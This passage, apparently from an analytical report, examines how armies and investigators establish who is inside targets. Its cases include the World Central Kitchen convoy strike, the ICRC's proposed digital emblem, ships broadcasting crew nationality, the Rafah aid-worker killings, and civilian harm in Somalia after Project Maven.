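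The charity's requests listed the vehicles, the people (with photographs) and the planned route. An Israeli liaison office approved the requests and passed them to the army's Southern Command, which sent out the convoy's movements in an annex some hours after the main order. The details never reached the brigade or the drone operator. The vehicles had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the operator couldn't see it in the dark.

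The brigade was therefore watching a convoy it knew little about when a locally hired guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air. The brigade's officers took this for a Hamas hijacking. The charity had a strict rule against weapons, and its notice had not mentioned armed guards. The liaison office said it would have refused a request for them.

The brigade's attack cell told the liaison office that there were armed people on the convoy, and the office tried to check with the charity's staff. It eventually reached the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a worker who had gone ahead to the warehouse. He replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the vehicles were hit, so the liaison office evidently didn't know how close the brigade was to firing.

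At the warehouse, officers asked to strike the escort vehicles, but a higher command refused because the vehicles were too near the aid trucks. The division commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The guards then drove north in their own vehicle, and the charity's three vehicles drove towards the coast. Brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and the order no longer protected the vehicles. A drone operator also thought he saw one of the charity's drivers put a gun in a vehicle, but the army later admitted he was mistaken.

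The National (2024) reported the army's finding that a commander "assumed that the gunmen were located inside the accompanying vehicles". The attackers themselves made this claim about who was aboard, and it was false. Binskin could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards with links to Hamas. Even if it had, the gunmen the drone had been watching had left in a different vehicle.

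The three strikes took four minutes. Survivors of the first ran to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second ran to the third. The first strike probably killed one person and the next two killed six. The army said the later strikes broke its rules because nobody had identified the vehicles again. It dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three commanders.

Binskin blamed the lost notice, the unannounced weapons and the lack of direct communication with the convoy, but he thought the army's own controls should still have prevented the attack. He recommended reliable real-time communication, markers visible by day and night, and sharing the vehicles' GPS positions with the army. Live positions would probably have helped most, because the convoy had left its notified route. Software that matched vehicles only against the approved route might have failed to recognise the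 convoy even if the notice had reached the brigade. But live positions also show an army where aid workers are at all times, and Binskin acknowledged that sharing them would take a high degree of trust.

### How the digital emblem works

Nobody at the brigade knew the details of the charity's notice, so the question of whether it was genuine did not arise. The digital emblem addresses that separate question. It would be a counterpart of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal that a machine could read and verify as authentic.

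The ICRC's proposed digital emblem would mark computer systems, such as a hospital's servers, so that military hackers know the law protects those systems. It does not cover ships, aircraft or lorries. The emblem would warn attackers but not stop them, and D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC on law and technology, stress that it is not a cybersecurity tool. They call it a complement to the painted emblem.

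According to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation considered several designs and chose the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out how it would work:

1. A hospital creates a pair of digital keys. It signs files with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.
2. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also limit which network addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem lasts.
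3. The hospital signs the emblem itself, a short file that lists the protected addresses and the dates between which it is valid.
4. Before attacking an address, a military unit looks for an emblem. Its software checks the signatures and dates, and whether the endorsement covers that address.
5. The software compares the endorser's key with the keys the unit already trusts and returns one of eight results. The strongest means that an outside authority whose key the unit trusts has endorsed the emblem.

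Organisations must also record their main keys in public logs, so that they can't show different keys to different people or later deny having used one. Each state or other competent authority decides whom to authorise, as it does with painted emblems, and no central body issues the digital ones.

The unit must be able to check for an emblem without the hospital noticing. If checking set off an alert, an army could put emblems on its own systems to detect approaching hackers, and hackers would then stop checking. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a checker could hide among a large enough number of other users. One way is to publish emblems through the domain name system, the internet's address directory, where a request for an emblem can pass through the same shared servers as ordinary traffic.

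If this secrecy keeps the hospital from knowing who has read its emblem, the hospital can't later prove that the attacker knew about the protection. At most, it can show that the emblem was available to read.

### What a signature can and cannot prove

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

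*ADEM Core Specification* lets users choose which keys to trust, and suggests that military units could trust those of their own state or its allies. But the hospitals a unit might attack are mostly the enemy's, and the enemy's government will usually have endorsed them. The unit can verify that the endorsement came from that government without knowing whether the government is lying. An endorsement from a neutral body would be more reliable if that body had visited the hospital.

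Fainchtein and colleagues describe the same limit for diplomatic bags, which customs officers may not open. A digital emblem could show that a bag belongs to an embassy, but not whether anyone has tampered with it. They also list civil flights as a possible use. The emblem would carry the tail number, the flight plan and perhaps a partly redacted manifest, to assert that the plane has no military cargo. Signing the manifest would not prove what is in the hold.

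In the invented case, a digital signature on the ministry's announcement would show the officer that the ministry had really made it. If the announcement included details that the radar could match, software could immediately link it to the right plane. Six copies of the same signed file would also be easy to recognise as copies. But if the ministry lies on 10% of its flights without prisoners, it can sign those lies too, so the officer's estimate would stay at 32%.

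*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) addresses dishonest use by the people who run a protected system, such as routing military operations through it. It proposes replacing the fixed file with a freshly generated proof. This is closer to an inspection, but a cargo hold would be much harder to cover because the enemy controls any camera inside it.

### Ships that broadcast their crew's nationality

Merchant ships already broadcast unsigned claims about their contents. A ship's transponder broadcasts a destination that the crew types in by hand, and some crews use that field for other messages. In March 2026, during the war on Iran, at least eight ships around the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman replaced their destination with messages such as "CHINA OWNER&CREW", according to AP's *Ships identify themselves as Chinese around Strait of Hormuz during Iran war* (2026). China is Iran's most important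 economic partner, and the operators apparently hoped that Iranian forces would leave the ships alone.

Ana Subasic, an analyst at the shipping data company Kpler, told AP that nobody strictly verifies these messages in real time. In Prothom Alo's *Ships brandish China-links to weave through Strait of Hormuz*, she said they don't always mean that the owner is Chinese. The same story mentions the Guan Yuan Fu Xing, a cargo ship that got through the strait safely two days after it began broadcasting "CHINA OWNER". One safe passage is weak evidence that the message helped, since ships without such messages may have got through too.

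Crews had already done the same in the Red Sea during the Houthi attacks on shipping, with one broadcasting "All Crew Muslim". Security sources quoted in GDN Online's *Ships broadcast nationality and faith messages to avoid Red Sea attacks* doubted that this would help, because the Houthis had much deeper intelligence on ships. Breakwave Advisors' *Four in five vessels talk their way past Bab el-Mandeb* counted 175 tanker passages through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea in thirteen days of summer 2026. The "four in five" includes ships with any text beyond a plain port name. Only 55 of the passages, just under a third, carried an explicit message about, for example, the crew, the cargo or armed guards.

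These messages appeal to the attacker's politics rather than to a legal protection, since the law of war doesn't protect a sailor for being Chinese or Muslim. A signature from the crew would add little, because the crew could sign a false message as easily as type one. A signature from China's shipping register would be strong evidence of who owns the ship, because the register records ownership, but much weaker evidence of who is currently aboard.

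### Standards and government support in 2026

The digital emblem is still a prototype. The ICRC presented it on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, and began a second phase of development that will take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). Several national Red Cross societies have tested it. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported that the question of who could certify an organisation as humanitarian still has to be settled in this phase.

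Two bodies are working on technical standards for digital emblems. One is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Its working group must finish a list of requirements, then an overall architecture, then a protocol. The group had planned to put the requirements to a final round of comments in November 2025, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. In late July 2026 it was still dealing with those comments and only then turning to the architecture.

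The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, started two technical reports on digital emblems in December 2025 (ITU-T, *LS on initiation of two new work items on digital emblem*, 2026). The report on emblems under the law of war is due in January 2028. ITU-T's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* lists the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Microsoft and the chip and software company Broadcom as its supporters.

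Governments have supported the project in general terms. In October 2024, an international conference open to all 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions adopted by consensus a resolution encouraging the ICRC to keep consulting states about the emblem. According to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026), a state-backed internet conference in Wuzhen, China, chose the project as one of its outstanding cases in November 2026. Neither the resolution nor the selection commits any state to recognise the emblem.

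To give the digital emblem legal force, states would have to amend an annex to Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. They used the annex in 1977 to introduce a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, because crews couldn't see a painted cross at night. But the United States has never ratified Protocol I, so an amendment would not by itself bind it.

### Marked targets and stolen keys

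An attacker who ignores the law can use protective marks as a list of targets. Critics have worried since the project's early days that a digital emblem would point out "soft targets", as SecurityWeek reported. Hospitals are good targets for ransom because they can't go long without their systems. Some states also attack aid organisations whose work they dislike.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, answers that some people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, and that the marks turned out to protect them. That argument is reasonable for armies, which have commanders and courts martial and want their own ambulances spared, but it hardly applies to criminals. The extra danger may be small for a large hospital, whose address any attacker can already find, and larger for a small clinic that attackers had not noticed. Fainchtein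 and colleagues therefore want each organisation to be able to remove its emblem when it judges that the risk outweighs the benefit.

Notices about journeys carry a similar risk, because an enemy can use the route and timetable to work out where an aid convoy will be. With a prisoner flight, the side receiving the notice usually has its own soldiers aboard and little reason to attack them, but the details might help a third party or a unit that wants to wreck the exchange.

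A thief who steals a hospital's private key can sign false emblems that every system trusting the hospital's endorsement will accept, whereas a false red cross painted on a lorry misleads only those who see that lorry. The theft may go unnoticed for a long time, especially where weapons act alone. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes an emblem that autonomous weapons could read, notes that a drone might spare a target because of its emblem without its operators finding out. The operators would then have no reason to ask whether the emblem was genuine. Once they discovered a theft, they might stop trusting real emblems as well, which is another instance of the compliance paradox.

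Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key. If an endorsement covers only the hospital's own addresses, a thief cannot use it to protect a military server elsewhere. Keys can expire quickly, and the authority can revoke one it knows is stolen. But a battery at the front may have no internet connection, so it may be relying on a list of revoked keys it downloaded that morning.

If armies ever extend signed emblems to aircraft, each could cover one plane, one route and a few hours, so a stolen copy would be useless the next day. Drones and batteries should log every target they spare because of an emblem, and staff should check a sample of those cases.

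## Establishing after a strike who was there

Staff can learn from a target they struck or spared only if somebody finds out afterwards who was in it. Armed forces routinely assess their strikes, but mostly to check whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. A drone camera above the wreck can show that within minutes, but it seldom shows who the dead were. The people watching may assume that what they believed before the strike was correct.

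In July 2016, American special forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. Azmat Khan wrote in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* that they had hit houses. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, American forces saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and struck the building. The New York Times reports that a military review found the object was a child, who died in the strike.

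### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | How someone can fake or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and drone images | What stood at the site and when it changed | Edit a picture, give it a false date, or keep the footage secret |
| Video from the ground | Markings, clothing, sounds and the order of events | Reuse old footage, generate a scene, cut the beginning, or destroy the phone |
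| Lists of names | Whom to look for, and which families can confirm it | Name prisoners who are somewhere else |
| Remains | Identity, and sometimes the cause of death | Return only some of them, or return them late |
| Intercepted messages | What people in or near the target said at the time | Stage a conversation for listeners, fake a voice, or release selected extracts |
| Witnesses | Things no sensor recorded | Threaten, coerce or detain them |

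Investigators usually need several kinds of evidence. DNA from the Il-76 crash, for instance, identified most of the remains but couldn't show where the men had died.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have had to investigate whether their own strikes killed Israeli hostages. The IDF's *Summary of the investigation into the circumstances of the deaths* concludes that an air strike on a Hamas commander in November 2023 very probably also killed three hostages. The investigators relied on the location of the bodies, the weapon's performance, intelligence and pathology, and said they could not be certain. Their conclusion is more believable because it counts against the IDF. In another case, six hostages' bodies lay in a tunnel near the site of a strike. The strike could have been blamed for their deaths, but pathologists found signs of gunshots, according to the IDF's *Summary of the Investigation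 Regarding the Circumstances of the Deaths*.

Sometimes the people in the target can say who is there. In January 2024, Israeli forces in Gaza City fired on a car carrying five-year-old Hind Rajab and her relatives. Her 15-year-old cousin Layan telephoned the Palestine Red Crescent Society until gunshots ended her call, and Hind then stayed on the line for hours. *Israeli military to open criminal probes into 2 Gaza attacks* (Muller, 2026) reports that the Red Crescent was meanwhile asking the army for permission to rescue her, so it presumably told the army, correctly, who was in the car. Rescuers recovered her body twelve days later. The recording of the call survives because a dispatcher outside the battle zone made it.

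### The aid workers near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 people on a road in Tel al-Sultan, near Rafah in southern Gaza. Eight worked for the Red Crescent, six for the Palestinian Civil Defence, which runs rescue services, and one for the UN. The troops shot at an ambulance, about an hour later at the convoy that came looking for it, and then at UN vehicles.

The army's first accounts were wrong about whether the vehicles had their lights on, which anyone present could have checked. On 28 March it admitted firing on ambulances, which it said troops had considered suspicious. Three days later a spokesman said the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. The IDF's *The Incident on March 23rd* (2025), dated 2 April, repeated this and said the troops had killed "a number of Hamas and Islamic Jihad terrorists". On the same day Munther Abed,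 a medic who survived the first shooting, told an interviewer that the lights had been on.

At that point, outsiders had only the conflicting accounts of the army and a medic. A video on the phone of another medic, Refaat Radwan, whose body had lain in a mass grave for a week, settled the dispute. Michigan Public's *Palestinian medics say a video of Gaza rescue crews under fire refutes* (2025) reports that the Red Crescent said it obtained the video from his family. The video shows marked vehicles with their emergency lights flashing and crews in reflective clothing when the shooting starts. The army had to withdraw its statement about the lights.

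The Israeli army's revised account said its troops had first fired at a vehicle carrying three Hamas members, and had seen the convoy as a threat because it stopped alongside. But that vehicle was an ambulance. Major General Yoav Har-Even, who led the army's inquiry, said the commander believed his unit had met Hamas forces, took the next vehicles for reinforcements and opened fire from 100 feet. According to The Washington Post's *IDF says 'misunderstanding' led to killings of Gaza emergency workers*, Har-Even also said the commander fired at a UN pickup truck minutes later, after the unit had realised it had killed unarmed paramedics.

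The commander's belief about the first vehicle was therefore his main reason for shooting at the second group. Targeting software can make the same mistake if it treats a vehicle as hostile because it stopped beside one already labelled hostile. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes this kind of chaining, in which each algorithm's errors pass to the next.

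The army had other evidence from the start. The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) lists surveillance footage, radio recordings and debriefings of the troops among the inquiry's material. According to the BBC's *'Professional failures' led to killing of Gaza medics, IDF inquiry says*, the army dismissed the deputy commander for an "incomplete and inaccurate report during the debrief", so the false statement about the lights may have come from the troops' reports.

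#### What the commander could see

The inquiry still said that the commander hadn't recognised the ambulances. The Times of Israel's *Investigation finds no evidence rescue workers were executed* reports the inquiry's explanation that he could see only the fire engine from his position, took it for an ordinary truck and could not fully see its lights.

*Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026), by the sound investigators Earshot and the spatial reconstruction group Forensic Architecture, places the soldiers on high ground with nothing blocking their view. The investigators built a three-dimensional model of the site from satellite images and photographs, then used the echoes in the recordings to work out where each shooter stood. An echo that arrives a tenth of a second after the shot itself has travelled about 34 metres further, so if the positions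 of the phone and the reflecting surfaces are known, the delays narrow down where the shot came from.

Analysts counted at least 910 gunshots in three recordings, 844 of them in Radwan's video within five and a half minutes. At least 93% of the shots in those minutes went towards the vehicles and the aid workers. At least eight came from between the vehicles, one of them from within four metres of a medic whose voice is not heard again. The army's inquiry rejected the allegation of executions.

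The investigators used Red Crescent recordings and interviews with two survivors, and they had no access to the soldiers. Their model relied on coarse elevation data, at 30 metres, though they refined it with photographs. But they cite a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the army's own reconstruction with the commanding officer had shown that the flashing lights would have been clearly visible. If the report is right, that reconstruction, which was part of the army's inquiry, is the best evidence against the inquiry's published findings.

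The troops also crushed the vehicles and covered the bodies. Earshot and Forensic Architecture regard this as deliberate concealment. According to Israel National News, the army concluded that crushing the vehicles was wrong but denied trying to hide anything, saying it had discussed the incident with the UN and other organisations. Whatever the motive, these actions kept outsiders from examining the site for days. The army also held the second surviving medic for 37 days without charge.

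#### "Six were Hamas"

The army has maintained that six of the dead belonged to Hamas. When it announced this in early April 2025, it gave no names or further evidence, DW reported. Har-Even said later that month that the army would name them. The army repeated the number in August 2026.

The claim might be true, but it can't justify the shooting, because by the army's own account it identified the six only afterwards. An army that says after a strike that fighters were aboard has as much reason to distort the truth as a ministry that says prisoners were aboard.

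In August 2026, almost seventeen months after its "suspicious vehicles" account, the army opened a criminal investigation, saying that the firing "raises a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct". It might never have done so without the phone. Muller reports that in the same announcement the army opened an investigation into the Hind Rajab case but not into the strikes on the World Central Kitchen convoy.

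### Fabricated and altered pictures

The simplest way to forge footage is to put a new caption on an old video, which doesn't need AI. A forger can also edit a real picture or generate one with an AI model. In 2019, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) accused the Somali armed group al-Shabaab of using old or doctored footage to claim civilian casualties and of coercing local people into false statements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

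Al-Shabaab had an obvious motive, so the accusation is plausible, but the fact that some footage was doctored doesn't mean that a particular video is false. AFRICOM's own claims were also unreliable. In April 2018 it announced that a strike near the town of El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

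Altered satellite pictures are a greater danger in cases like the school at Minab, where much depends on when a wall appeared. Anyone with image-editing software could remove the wall from a picture, or add it to one taken before it was built. But several companies and governments photograph the same places, so an investigator can compare the picture with others from the same weeks. The investigator can also check the length of the wall's shadow, which is the wall's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A three-metre wall casts a three-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about five metres when it is at 30. If the shadow is the wrong length, the date, the time or the wall is false. Earshot and Forensic Architecture used the same relation to calculate the heights of buildings from their shadows.

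Establishing who was there takes hours or days. Investigators after a strike have that time, unlike an officer with a plane about to leave range, but by then a false picture may have reached millions of people. Software that estimates whether a picture is AI-generated is quicker but easy to trust too much, because a forger can keep adjusting the picture until it passes. AI "enhancement" can also mislead honest investigators. A program that sharpens a blurred drone image fills in detail based on the images it was trained on, so it can add a rifle or a red cross that the camera never recorded.

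AI is more useful for searching. It can search hundreds of hours of footage for every ambulance, transcribe and translate recorded calls, or pick out the buildings that changed between two satellite passes. A person then has to check each result against the original, but the search can find things that nobody would otherwise have had time to look for.

Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. The Israeli army did not call Radwan's video a fabrication. If it had, outsiders could still have checked that the phone came from his grave, that Abed had described the lights two days before the video came out, and that the Red Crescent's call recordings matched the video. A convincing fake would have to be consistent with all of this evidence.

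### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

The best attempt so far to compare civilian harm before and after an armed force began to use AI targeting covers Somalia. Project Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base there in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) compares the two years before with the two years after, using the records of Airwars, which collects local reports of civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

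| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from strikes being deadlier on average. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. With only 64 strikes in the first period, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

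Maven may have caused more strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. But shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced the same figures without AI.

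The counts also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, puts civilian deaths in the better-supported incidents since 2007 at between 91 and 167. The study's two minimums add up to 104 for just four years, so they probably include weaker reports. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that careless use of Airwars' data can lead to wrong conclusions about the trend. But the American military had confirmed only five civilian deaths over the whole campaign, and its record at El Buur gives little reason to prefer its count.

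Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the data support this. But they don't show that it failed to reduce harm, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the new rules without it. Early Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, but that figure may not apply to Somalia, where developers had collected thousands of hours of training footage. Palantir, which took a leading role after Google left the project in 2018, told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

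To test that, researchers would have to compare similar strikes made under the same rules with and without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not have kept track. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the killing of a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in Iraq in 2024, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

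The software's part is clearer in at least one case. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm and two of his friends died. He said they were on their way home from work. If he is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle and the mistake was about who was in it. The American military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

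### Why the next decision depends on the answer

An uncorrected error can be used as evidence in later analysis. If a database still listed the houses at Tokhar as staging areas where 85 fighters were killed, an analyst looking at a similar hamlet would find what looked like a confirmed precedent, and developers might use the images to train a model to recognise staging areas. A wrong label can last for years, as the one on the Minab school did.

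Estimates of how often the enemy lies also depend on establishing who was there, because their only basis is a record of past claims and what turned out to be true. Suppose an enemy says that protected people are in twenty targets, the attacker strikes all twenty, and the claim was true of eight. If reviewers count the dead as fighters unless somebody proves otherwise, and so confirm only two of the eight true claims, the record will show that 10% of such claims are true instead of 40%. An officer who holds fire whenever the chance that protected people are present is at least 20% would hold fire on the correct record and strike on the false one. Reviewers would then assess that strike the same way and add the result to the same record.

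If reviewers instead accept every video the enemy publishes, they will overestimate how often its claims are true, and an officer who relies on their estimate may later let a plane full of missiles land.

Strikes alone are a poor sample of the enemy's claims about who is aboard, because officers tend to fire when they find the claim least believable. Staff also have to follow up the targets that officers spare, for example by asking the exchange office whether the named prisoners reached the crossing.

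The Rafah debriefing shows why the unit that fired shouldn't keep this record. Outsiders also find cases that armies miss. The American-led coalition against Islamic State has admitted 1,437 civilian casualties, and many of those cases began with a referral from Airwars, whose own count of deaths is at least 8,198. The coalition has strike logs and footage that Airwars lacks, so the gap doesn't prove that Airwars is right about every case, but neither side can settle the number alone. Armies and outside investigators sometimes converge. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted in 2026 that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians.

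This comparison has become harder in Somalia. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it had launched at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

Many cases will stay unresolved, and the record needs a separate category for them. If staff record every unconfirmed claim as a lie, the next officer will trust the enemy less because of claims that no one showed to be false.
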